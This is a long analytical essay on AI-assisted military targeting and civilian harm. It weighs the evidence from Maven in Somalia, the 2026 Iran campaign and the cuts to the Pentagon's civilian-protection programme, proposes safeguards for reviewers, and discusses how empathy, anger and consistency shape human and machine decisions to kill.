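The need for speed is greatest when the target is a launcher about to fire and least when it is a fixed building in a planned attack. The building in Minab had stood for years, and the attackers chose when to strike. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot choose a faster method and then use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is already a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and cites US Army guidance from 2016.

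Speed can also increase civilian harm even when every strike is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets a year and a system that finds 50 a day. A reviewer who checks one target at a time would not see the total harm from so many strikes.

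He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest a stricter proportionality rule for attacks that use decision support. The rule could make a strike presumptively unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky presents the underlying concern as a theoretical argument and says it is still unclear whether forces would cause less destruction without these systems.

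### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reviewers could record their own estimate before they see the machine's. The machine's number then cannot influence their first estimate, and supervisors can later check whether revising it helped. But participants in the aircraft experiments always answered first, and some still switched from correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much answering first helps. This approach would also be hard to apply to the choice of target, because a reviewer who opens a file already knows that the site has been flagged. It would work better for narrower questions, such as how many people live in a building.

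Displays could also show ranges and missing data. A casualty estimate might read "2 to 11" instead of "5", with a note that nobody has checked the building's use for ten years. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that reviewers can use such warnings, although the experiment did not test ranges or missing data.

Explanations of the software's recommendations carry more risk. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to approve the software's targets as those from human officers, which is an improvement only if the targets are right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

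A compulsory pause would keep reviewers from approving a target in seconds. With a minimum of ten minutes per target, 20 hypothetical reviewers working around the clock could approve at most 2,880 targets a day, so the pause would also limit the number of strikes. It would need an exception for urgent threats, which commanders might overuse. There are good general reasons for patience, but there is little direct evidence that a timer improves targeting decisions. Reviewers might simply wait for it to run out unless they had a specific check to complete.

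Hudson proposes a longer pause after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The armed force would stop using the system in similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. The pause could stop the same fault from causing another strike. The ICRC has likewise recommended retesting or suspending systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality.

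A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of wrong targets, both will miss only 4%. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a false record that both trust, both will miss about 11%. Reading the same screen more carefully would not catch the errors from that record, but checking a separate source, such as a current map or a list from an aid organisation, could catch some of them.

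Armed forces could compare these remedies in exercises by adding to the queue targets with known faults, such as a school still recorded under an old military code. They could then count how many faults reviewers catch when they have thirty minutes, six minutes or one minute per target.

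## What is known about the effect on civilians

Exercises can measure how many planted faults a reviewer catches, but finding out whether fewer civilians die when an armed force uses AI requires records of real strikes. In 2022 Larry Lewis, the analyst who had called for the US military to test its casualty estimates, and his colleague Andrew Ilachinski argued for the research organisation CNA that AI could reduce harm to civilians. Their claim is plausible for several causes of past civilian harm, but the public evidence from Syria, Somalia and Iran neither confirms nor refutes it.

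### How AI could reduce harm

Different causes of harm call for different kinds of help from software.

| Cause of harm | What software could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian arrives after staff have made the casualty estimate | Detect people on live video and alert the crew | Cameras do not show people indoors |
| Staff mistake a civilian for a fighter | Keep track of one person or vehicle among many, and flag weak evidence | Video rarely shows who people are or what they intend |
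| A record is out of date, as at Minab | Compare it with recent images and public maps | The newer sources may also be wrong |
| Staff do not know who is inside a building | Combine phone data, images and reports from aid groups | Many displaced people have no working phone |

All of these uses produce a warning or a better estimate, which protects civilians only if someone has the time and authority to act on it.

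In August 2021 a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if the project's work on drone video had not been delayed. Software that detected people might have warned the crew about civilians near the target, but it probably would not have corrected the mistaken belief that the target was a threat, because that belief was based on how people interpreted a man's behaviour.

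A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that AI can quickly detect civilians and warning signs that people miss, though he considers its net effect on civilian deaths unclear. Manson's book describes a live US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Such a detection could lead soldiers to spare a villager or to kill one, depending on who they think is hiding.

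### The strike at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. They directed most of their surveillance at the compound. About 300 metres away, Barakat, a 35-year-old man, was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The attack killed both of Barakat's friends, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

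The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the commander knew about the vehicle, or why he judged it a threat.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to infer that the people in it were hostile. A more accurate detector would not have prevented that mistake. If the detector had been less sensitive, it might have missed the vehicle, and the three men might have driven home.

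### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at a base used by US special forces. Shabibi's analysis, a joint project of *The Intercept* and Airwars, compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

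| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. At the earlier number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

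The higher toll per strike could be partly due to chance. The comparison is between about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still appear roughly one time in four.

#### How firm the counts are

The comparison includes at least 104 deaths in four years. In its first estimate for Somalia, Airwars estimated that US forces had likely killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007, out of 284 alleged deaths. The lower figure is below 104 even though it goes back to 2007, so the comparison may include weaker reports that Airwars left out of its first minimum, or deaths that it recorded only later.

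Other counts are much lower. For 2018, the first full year with Maven, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 45 air and drone strikes and between 2 and 11 civilian deaths. When Airwars published its first estimate, US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian deaths in more than a decade. The command's denials are weak evidence that the true number was so low. The Intercept (2019) described a dead man whom the military had classed as a terrorist, although he was apparently not even "associated with al Shabaab", the armed group it was fighting.

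The choice of count matters less for the comparison if Airwars applied the same standard to both periods. But local reporting may have improved between them, which would make the later period look deadlier even if it wasn't.

#### Looser rules for strikes

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard for US strikes from near certainty to reasonable certainty that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and US forces relied more on private contractors.

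These changes could by themselves produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. The number of strikes was already rising before Maven could have had much effect. US forces carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number a year earlier (Purkiss, 2018). Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The period "before Maven" also includes about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones.

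US forces also did not use Maven throughout the later period. Kraus reports that operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it, and that even after they found some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes it contributed to.

Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the same figures are not evidence that Maven caused the rise either, although his headline suggests it did. In response to his questions, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny reports no company data to support this.

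### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The war on Iran is a much larger case, with 13,000 targets in 38 days. Its first day had more than 1,000 targets, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026).

Counts of the dead and injured measure different things. In July, The Intercept cited a World Health Organization toll for the period before a ceasefire collapsed that month. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* gives a figure for civilians, and was written several weeks after the Pentagon's inspector general issued a report in May.

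| Source | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | People killed in Iran | 3,375 |
| Just Security | Civilian casualties in Iran | at least 1,700 |
| Airwars | Incidents that reportedly harmed civilians | hundreds |
| US Central Command | Active civilian-casualty investigations in May | 1 |

The World Health Organization's total does not separate civilians from fighters, and it includes people killed in Israel's bombing of Iran. Central Command's count of 13,629 munitions excludes Israeli weapons, so the ratio of about one death for every four munitions is meaningless.

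The United States conducted only one investigation, but that does not show how much harm it did. In May, Admiral Cooper told a senator that Central Command had not examined public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his staff had spent the weekend reviewing the reports, and that only the one about the Minab school matched a US strike. Just Security points out that this contradicts what civil-society groups have documented.

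A weekend may be long enough to compare 40 reported places with a list of strikes, but not to establish how many people died at each place. If the list records where weapons were aimed but not where they missed, the comparison could also wrongly rule out a report of civilian harm from a missed strike. In July Central Command told The Intercept that it had no updates on its investigations. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab.

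### Why these figures cannot isolate AI's effect

A simple identity separates two ways in which AI could change the number of deaths:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

If software halved the deaths per strike but let a force carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by 50%. The software would look like an improvement if judged only by deaths per strike, so an assessment needs both figures. Advocates could argue that a faster campaign might end a war sooner and save lives that neither figure includes, but they would need evidence for that.

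To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. In Somalia, the rules changed at about the same time as AI came into use. Before the war on Iran, the Pentagon expanded Maven and cut most of the staff who worked on protecting civilians. If harm rose, the cause could be AI, the cuts or the White House's wish for an overwhelming first day. Comparing the Iran campaign with an earlier war would not help much, because the enemy, the targets and the cities were different.

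The US military also says it does not know which strikes used AI. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When reporters asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars (2026). Jessica Dorsey said in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know this. Without that information, even the military cannot compare strikes that used AI with those that did not.

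### Comparing predicted and actual harm

Casualty estimates are calibrated if they match actual casualties on average. For example, strikes estimated to cause two deaths should cause an average of two. Staff can check this only if they record the estimated and actual deaths for every strike, including strikes that harmed nobody. A program that learns from past strikes also needs the actual outcomes to correct its errors.

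Partial records of civilian deaths can be worse than none. Suppose staff estimate two deaths for each of 100 strikes, or 200 in all. Investigators examine only the five strikes that journalists drew attention to, and find eight dead in each. The force records zero deaths for the other 95. The records show 40 deaths, so the estimates look five times too high. But if the unexamined strikes killed three people each, the true total is 325 and the estimates were much too low. A program trained on these records would learn to lower the estimates, when they should be raised.

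The standard of proof can lead to an undercount of civilian deaths. US forces accept a report of civilian harm if it is more likely than not to be true. If ten separate reports each describe one death and each has a 40% chance of being true, about four of those people are probably dead, but a force that applied the standard to each report would record none. The standard may suit an official acknowledgement, but a database used for calibration needs to include such reports as "unresolved", with a probability if possible.

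One example is Africa Command's assessment of strikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia. The command confirmed that it had carried out strikes there on 14 and 15 November 2025, but concluded that the evidence did not sufficiently link them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, which relays Al Jazeera. It did not say whether it had interviewed relatives, hospital staff or other witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area between 16 and 18 November, but its data combine airstrikes with ground fighting and do not show who was responsible for the deaths. Recording either zero or 12 deaths from the strikes would therefore overstate what is known.

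The Pentagon can produce fuller counts of civilian casualties when it makes the effort. For its 2025 air campaign in Yemen, it acknowledged 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded, while Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 killed. The two death counts are close enough that analysts can try to reconcile them strike by strike.

### The US civilian-protection programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which included building such records. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by September 2025. It placed specialists in the regional commands. Some mapped where civilians lived and which services they depended on. Others worked as "red teams", which argue against a proposed strike to expose weak assumptions. After strikes, assessment cells examined reports of harm so that planners could learn from them.

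A shared database was supposed to hold the results in a standard form. The Army stopped funding it in 2025, after completing three of five planned test releases. The cancelled database was meant to support three of the nine purposes that the law sets for the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026).

#### The cuts

Shortly after taking office in 2025, Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the programme's staff, reduce the programme to a small office in Washington, or close it entirely. Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest of the three. Two asked to keep the full programme instead, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, but the Army's civilian leadership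 called the programme redundant.

The programme had just under 200 people before the cuts and about two dozen, some of them part-time, when the war on Iran began. Central Command was left with one specialist, down from 10 according to Cooper, or 16 according to ProPublica. It had said it needed at least nine. The whole effort had cost about $80 million a year.

*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that sources told CNN the shortage of such staff probably contributed to the Minab strike. This is plausible, because these specialists' work included checking how civilians used a site. But it is a judgement by unnamed officials, and a full team could also have missed the school among more than 1,000 targets in a day.

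#### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's May 2026 report found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline. As of February 2025, it had mostly completed seven and partly completed the other four. The steering committee last met in December 2024, and several commands then stopped work or let their specialists go.

Besides the cuts, the DoD Inspector General blames slow hiring and weak leadership by the steering committee, which did not name the offices responsible for each action until the final year. Some of the plan would probably have been late under any defense secretary.

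The inspector general reported that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which the law requires it to have, because it lacks many of the people and tools needed to carry the policy out. Just Security describes the report more strongly, as finding that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, disagreed that one was needed, and the report lists the recommendation as unresolved.

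#### Plans to restore it

In April 2026 Colby proposed to Hegseth that the programme restart with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. Every regional command could rebuild a team, and the Center of Excellence would move to the Joint Staff from the Army, which had wanted to close it. The commanders Hegseth had polled supported the plan, and ProPublica reported that the programme could soon be partly revived.

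Money is another obstacle. Congress provided $11.6 million for the 2026 fiscal year, although a Pentagon study had estimated the need at $72.8 million, and the department's 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated funding, according to Just Security. Colby wrote in his memo that the smaller staff could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Those tasks do not require a shared database, so restoring the staff would not by itself let analysts compare estimates with results.

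### Records and comparisons that would identify AI's effect

For each strike, an armed force would need to keep:

- which programs staff used, in which version, for which step, and what the programs recommended;
- the casualty estimate, with the population figures behind it;
- the rules in force, the rank of the person who approved the strike and the time spent on review;
- the deaths and injuries found afterwards, with the strength of the evidence and an entry for unresolved cases.

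It would also need to record the targets that staff considered and rejected. If staff reject a dangerous strike because of the software, that success won't appear in a list of strikes. Much of this could stay classified if independent analysts with clearance could use it. Publishing more is also possible. Thompson and colleagues note that the Netherlands has announced it will publish its assessments of civilian harm on a rolling and annual basis.

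In the easiest comparison, testers would run a warning tool on stored video and records of past strikes, some of which harmed civilians, without telling its operators which ones did. They would then count the harmful strikes it flagged and the false alarms it raised. This would test the claim that AI can catch the causes of past incidents, but not whether a commander would have heeded the warnings.

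A force could next run the tool during real operations, store its warnings without displaying them, and check later how many were right. This raises a moral problem, because people could die if nobody sees a correct warning. Sending every serious warning to a separate safety officer would reduce the problem but make the test less clean.

A force could measure the software's effect on actual harm by introducing it in some commands earlier than in others. Suppose two commands each have 40 civilian deaths per 100 strikes. The government then loosens the rules for both, but only one receives the software. Deaths rise to 44 per 100 strikes in the command with the software and to 60 in the other. A before-and-after comparison, like the one for Somalia, would make the software look harmful, but comparing the two commands suggests that it prevented 16 deaths per 100 strikes. This estimate holds only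 if the death rates in both commands would otherwise have changed in the same way, so analysts would need several years of earlier data to check that they usually did. They would also have to compare the number of strikes, in case the software had increased it.

If one strike in seven harms civilians, as in Somalia before Maven, a study would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to one in ten. The Somalia comparison covers 217 alleged strikes, which is far too few. The campaign against Iran would have provided enough in about a week if staff had recorded which strikes used the software and examined how each one affected civilians.

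## What empathy does in human decisions to kill

When someone calls off a strike, there is often no record of why. The reason may be a rule, a lawyer's advice or a high casualty estimate, or the person aiming the weapon may have looked at the people below and not wanted to kill them. As far as anyone knows, software has no such reluctance. Whether that leaves civilians much worse off depends on how often this reluctance protects them and how often soldiers' other feelings endanger them.

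### The children in the courtyard

In the invented garage strike, several children walk into the courtyard ten minutes before the crew is due to fire. Suppose the sensor operator, who steers the drone's camera, sees four small shapes with a round object moving between them. She works out that they are children playing football, that they don't know a strike is coming, and that they will probably stay until someone calls them in. This is cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person feels or faces. A woman then comes to the door, hears the drone and looks up, and the operator feels a little of her alarm. This is affective empathy, which means feeling something of what another person feels. The operator asks the commander to wait out of compassion, a concern for others' suffering that moves a person to relieve or spare it.

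Without cognitive empathy, she might have seen the shapes only as movement, not as children. Her alarm made them hard to ignore while everyone else was thinking about rockets, and compassion led her to ask for the strike to be stopped. Any of these steps can fail. She might understand the scene and feel nothing, or be so upset that she looks away. A rule to abort whenever new civilians appear could also stop the strike without anyone feeling anything, as long as someone noticed the children.

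Cognitive empathy does not protect anyone by itself, because a planner who understands that a militant goes home to his children at night can use that knowledge to bomb the house. *Ethics, Combat, and a Soldier's Decision to Kill*, by the US Army chaplain Wead (2015), describes a commander in Iraq who orders an 18-year-old driver not to stop for anything, even children in the road. Ambushers put the children there because they expect the soldiers' moral sense to make them brake.

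Psychologists often use "empathy" to mean something closer to compassion. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) argue that feeling for a person in need creates a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. For example, an operator who sees children on her screen could relieve her own distress by switching it off, but that would not satisfy a desire for the children to live.

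### Soldiers who declined to shoot

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Walzer (1977) collects five accounts by soldiers who had an enemy at their mercy and did not want to fire.

- In 1917 the poet Wilfred Owen and his company saw a lone German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out. Nobody offered to shoot because he looked too funny, and they soon took him prisoner.
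- Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him.
- In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a man ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this was "visibly a fellow-creature".
- At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan told one of his men to scare away a German who was wandering about, apparently enjoying the sunrise.
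- Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, watched Austrian soldiers drinking their morning coffee. When an officer lit a cigarette, Lussu wanted one too. Neither he nor his corporal would shoot.

All of these men were lawful targets. Walzer calls the refusals acts of kindness, in which soldiers did less than the rules of war permitted. In his view, an enemy soldier who is bathing has not regained his immunity, because he still belongs to a class of people trained and required to fight. None of the five accounts is about a civilian, so they bear on civilians only indirectly. If the sight of a man's trousers can stop a soldier from shooting someone he came to shoot, a similar recognition plausibly protects people he has no right to shoot.

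The accounts show that this kind of recognition occurs and that it can outweigh a strong sense of duty. Lussu believed in the war and wrote that he knew he ought to fire. The accounts do not show how often it happens. Orwell thought it happened all the time, but Walzer admits that he does not know what evidence Orwell had. Soldiers who had the same feeling and fired anyway have less reason to write about it, and those who felt nothing have no such story. The accounts also do not show that mercy saved lives overall. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. In Graves's case, the feeling kept him from firing, but someone else shot the man.

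S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, made the best-known attempt to quantify soldiers' reluctance to kill. He claimed that only about 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a given engagement. Later historians found little sign that he had collected the data systematically. Soldiers may also hold their fire because they are frightened or cannot see anyone to shoot at.

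In all five accounts, the soldier reacted to something he saw, such as a bath, a cigarette or a pair of trousers. A one-page target summary would almost certainly omit such details. Lussu wrote that the Austrian trenches had come to seem like uninhabited buildings until he saw men moving about in them. A commander looking at a marker on a map is in much the same position as Lussu was before he saw those men.

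### Drone crews

The roboticist Arkin warns in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that bombing Afghanistan from Nevada allows "numbed killing", since distance detaches people from the results of their weapons. But a drone crew's distance is only physical, because the crew may watch one household for days, which a fighter pilot never does.

In 2012 the *New York Times* reporter Elisabeth Bumiller interviewed about a dozen American drone pilots, sensor operators and analysts. They all described a certain intimacy with Afghan family life, but none spoke of feelings for Afghans that kept them awake at night. Long surveillance seems to have given them plenty of cognitive empathy, but they showed less sign of the other two kinds. They were serving personnel talking to a newspaper, so they had reason to sound composed. Former operators who have spoken publicly about their distress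 are no more representative, since people untroubled by the work rarely seek out reporters.

Watching people does not always lead to understanding them either. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours. Analysts studying the same video reported children, but the crew was looking for weapons and interpreted what it saw accordingly. It doubted the analysts' reports, and the convoy was described to the ground commander as hostile. Helicopters then attacked, killing between 15 and 23 civilians, depending on the count. Military investigators blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting.

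Compassion may also come too late. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *Breaking a Taboo, Army Confronts Guilt After Combat*, Jaffe (2005) quotes an officer who opened fire on a car fleeing a roadblock in Iraq. The officer wrote that he would never forget listening to the family react when they saw the inside of the car. That memory may make him slower to shoot at another car.

### Favouring one person over others

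In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), the psychologist Daniel Batson tested whether feeling empathy for one person makes people treat others unfairly. In one of the two experiments, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her remaining life more comfortable. The researchers asked half of them to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how she felt. All participants could then move Sheri to the front of the queue, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer.

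About a third of the objective listeners moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In the other experiment, participants assigned tasks to workers. Those who favoured the worker they felt for agreed that doing so was less fair and less moral, so their feelings had not changed their idea of fairness, even though they acted against it.

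A commander could make the same mistake. Suppose a drone is filming a child beside one target, and staff expect three civilian deaths at a second target that nobody has filmed. If seeing the child leads the commander to strike the second target instead, more people die because the drone was filming the first.

Empathy also depends on who the other person is. In an essay for the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson argues that concern for strangers probably evolved from parental care, so people should feel more of it for strangers who resemble their children than for strangers who resemble themselves. When he and his colleagues tested this, undergraduate women reported more sympathy for an injured child or dog than for an injured student. An experiment with students is weak evidence about soldiers, but if soldiers react similarly, civilian men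 will receive the least sympathy, although the law protects their lives as much as children's. Civilian men are also the civilians whom soldiers and software most easily mistake for fighters.

People also tend to feel more for their own side. Bryan Casler, a Marine, recalled rushing in an ambulance to collect a badly wounded soldier. He was excited until he saw from the uniform that the man was American, and then he was terrified. His testimony appears on the website of IVAW, a group of American veterans opposed to the Iraq war.

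But concern for one person can also spread to others like them. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) found that inducing empathy for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man improved participants' attitudes towards people with AIDS or homeless people in general. The researchers measured attitudes, though, while in the Sheri Summers experiment the other children were competing with her for the same treatment. A commander choosing between two targets faces a harder case like hers, where sparing some people can mean harming others.

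### Concern for large numbers

Empathy may also be a poor guide to how many people are at risk. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants five dollars for completing a survey and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one girl, Rokia, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding statistics to Rokia's story cut donations by about 40%.

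Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported in 2014 that concern may begin to fade with the second victim. People's feelings and willingness to donate could both be lower for two children than for one. Describing the children as a single unit, such as a family, reversed the decline.

Later work has weakened these findings. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between presenting an identified victim and helping, which would explain 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the Rokia study with 1,004 participants and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original ones gave real money, so this does not fully refute the 2007 result. But it suggests the problem is instead that people respond about equally to one victim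 and to many.

Empathy that stays the same as the number of victims rises is already a poor guide to decisions about strikes. Someone who would give two dollars to help one child and the same amount to help eight is giving 25 cents per child in the second case. A commander who feels as uneasy about three expected deaths from a small missile as about eleven from a large bomb cannot use that unease to choose between them. The casualty estimate shows the difference immediately, even if it is only roughly right.

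### Bloom's compassion guided by reasoning

The psychologist Paul Bloom draws on findings like these in *Against Empathy* (2016). He mainly objects to affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else. It leads us to favour people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and it is insensitive to how many people are suffering. It can also encourage violence, because sharing a victim's pain makes people want to hurt whoever they blame for it. Bloom would rely instead on compassion, which means caring about people's welfare without necessarily feeling what they feel, and on reasoning about how best to help them. He points to training experiments by Tania Singer and her colleagues, in which practising empathy with suffering people left participants distressed, while practising compassion produced warmer feelings.

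In the garage case, Bloom's commander would need to care whether the mother's children lived, but he would not need to share her alarm. He would need to care equally about the family on the second floor, whom he had not seen on camera. He would then ask which option spared the most people while still stopping the rockets.

Batson's experiments support this argument less well than they first appear to, because Batson typically measured empathy by asking participants how sympathetic, tender and compassionate they felt. By the definitions used here, the people who moved Sheri up the queue were acting largely out of compassion. Replacing empathy with compassion would therefore not remove the unfairness, and most of the correction has to come from the reasoning.

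Reasoning can also fail, because it depends on the facts available. A commander who calmly compares three deaths with eleven will still be wrong if nobody has noticed the children. Bloom can reply that noticing them takes cognitive empathy, which he does not want people to give up. But people usually look harder when they already care about what they might find, and the Uruzgan crew first went wrong in how they looked for civilians.

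### Anger, fear and the 2006 survey

Arkin makes a different case against relying on human feeling. Soldiers in danger feel fear and anger as well as compassion. Fear may lead them to shoot before they are sure of a target, and anger may lead them to take revenge on whoever is nearby. A robot need not put its own survival first, so it could risk being destroyed while it waits for better identification. This is one of his reasons for thinking robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, though he does not expect them to be perfect.

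His main evidence is a US Army mental-health survey from Iraq. Between August and October 2006, an Army team collected answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so as those with low levels. Arkin lists these further results:

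| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Soldiers who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. This fits Bloom's point about violence on behalf of victims, since grief for a friend is also a form of empathy.

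Wood (2007) reports in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that troops had not acted on such thoughts. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated someone, and even that figure may be too low. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), using the same survey, report in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that 13% of soldiers had damaged property needlessly and 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant, so at least 13% had done one or the other.

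These figures are limited evidence about killing, because the survey team defined mistreatment as theft, needless damage to property, or hitting or kicking someone. Combat could also explain the link with anger, since it makes soldiers angry and gives them more chances to mistreat people. Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade and found that combat exposure predicted mistreatment after they adjusted for other factors, while post-traumatic stress did not. The odds of mistreatment rose by about 7% with each extra point on their 45-point exposure scale, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. Warner's team did not measure anger separately.

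Their study also suggests that an army can reduce abuse without replacing its soldiers. Officers used clips from war films to lead discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about how to treat noncombatants. The share of soldiers who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% in the months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, but that drop could be due to chance. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who had heard their officers condemn abuse may have been less willing to admit to it. Even so, a fair test of Arkin's claim would compare a robot with well-trained and well-led soldiers rather than with the soldiers of 2006.

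Arkin later qualified his argument in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He expected robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". He also supported a moratorium on deploying them until they met international standards.

### What a machine without emotion would lose and gain

Arkin's argument is strongest for a soldier at a roadblock, who may have two seconds to decide whether a car contains a bomb. It is weaker for decision support, because analysts in a headquarters are rarely in danger from the people they are assessing. No public account of the Minab strike mentions fear or rage. In Gaza, the reported limit of 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative was an order. Anger after 7 October may well have influenced the people who gave it, but a machine without anger would have applied it too. Arkin lists both revenge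 and usefulness to the war effort among the reasons people kill civilians. Artificial intelligence has no desire for revenge, but its users can easily give it a goal that killing civilians would serve.

The clearest gain from a machine is consistency. A program can count twelve people as twelve whether or not a camera has shown their faces, and it can give a man of 30 the same weight as a child. It can do this at the end of a long night or the day after an attack has killed the staff's friends. This depends on someone having chosen decent weights and recorded the people.

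Leaving the decision to a program would lose the refusals that nobody planned. Orwell spared a man who was holding up his trousers, though no rule told him to. Other acts of mercy can be turned into rules. During the American Civil War, Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army said that soldiers should not fire on sentries except to drive them back, which protected lone men much like the ones Lussu and Orwell spared. A program could follow that rule without feeling anything. Walzer adds that protections of this kind never lasted, because they favoured the larger and better-equipped army and the weaker side refused to accept them.

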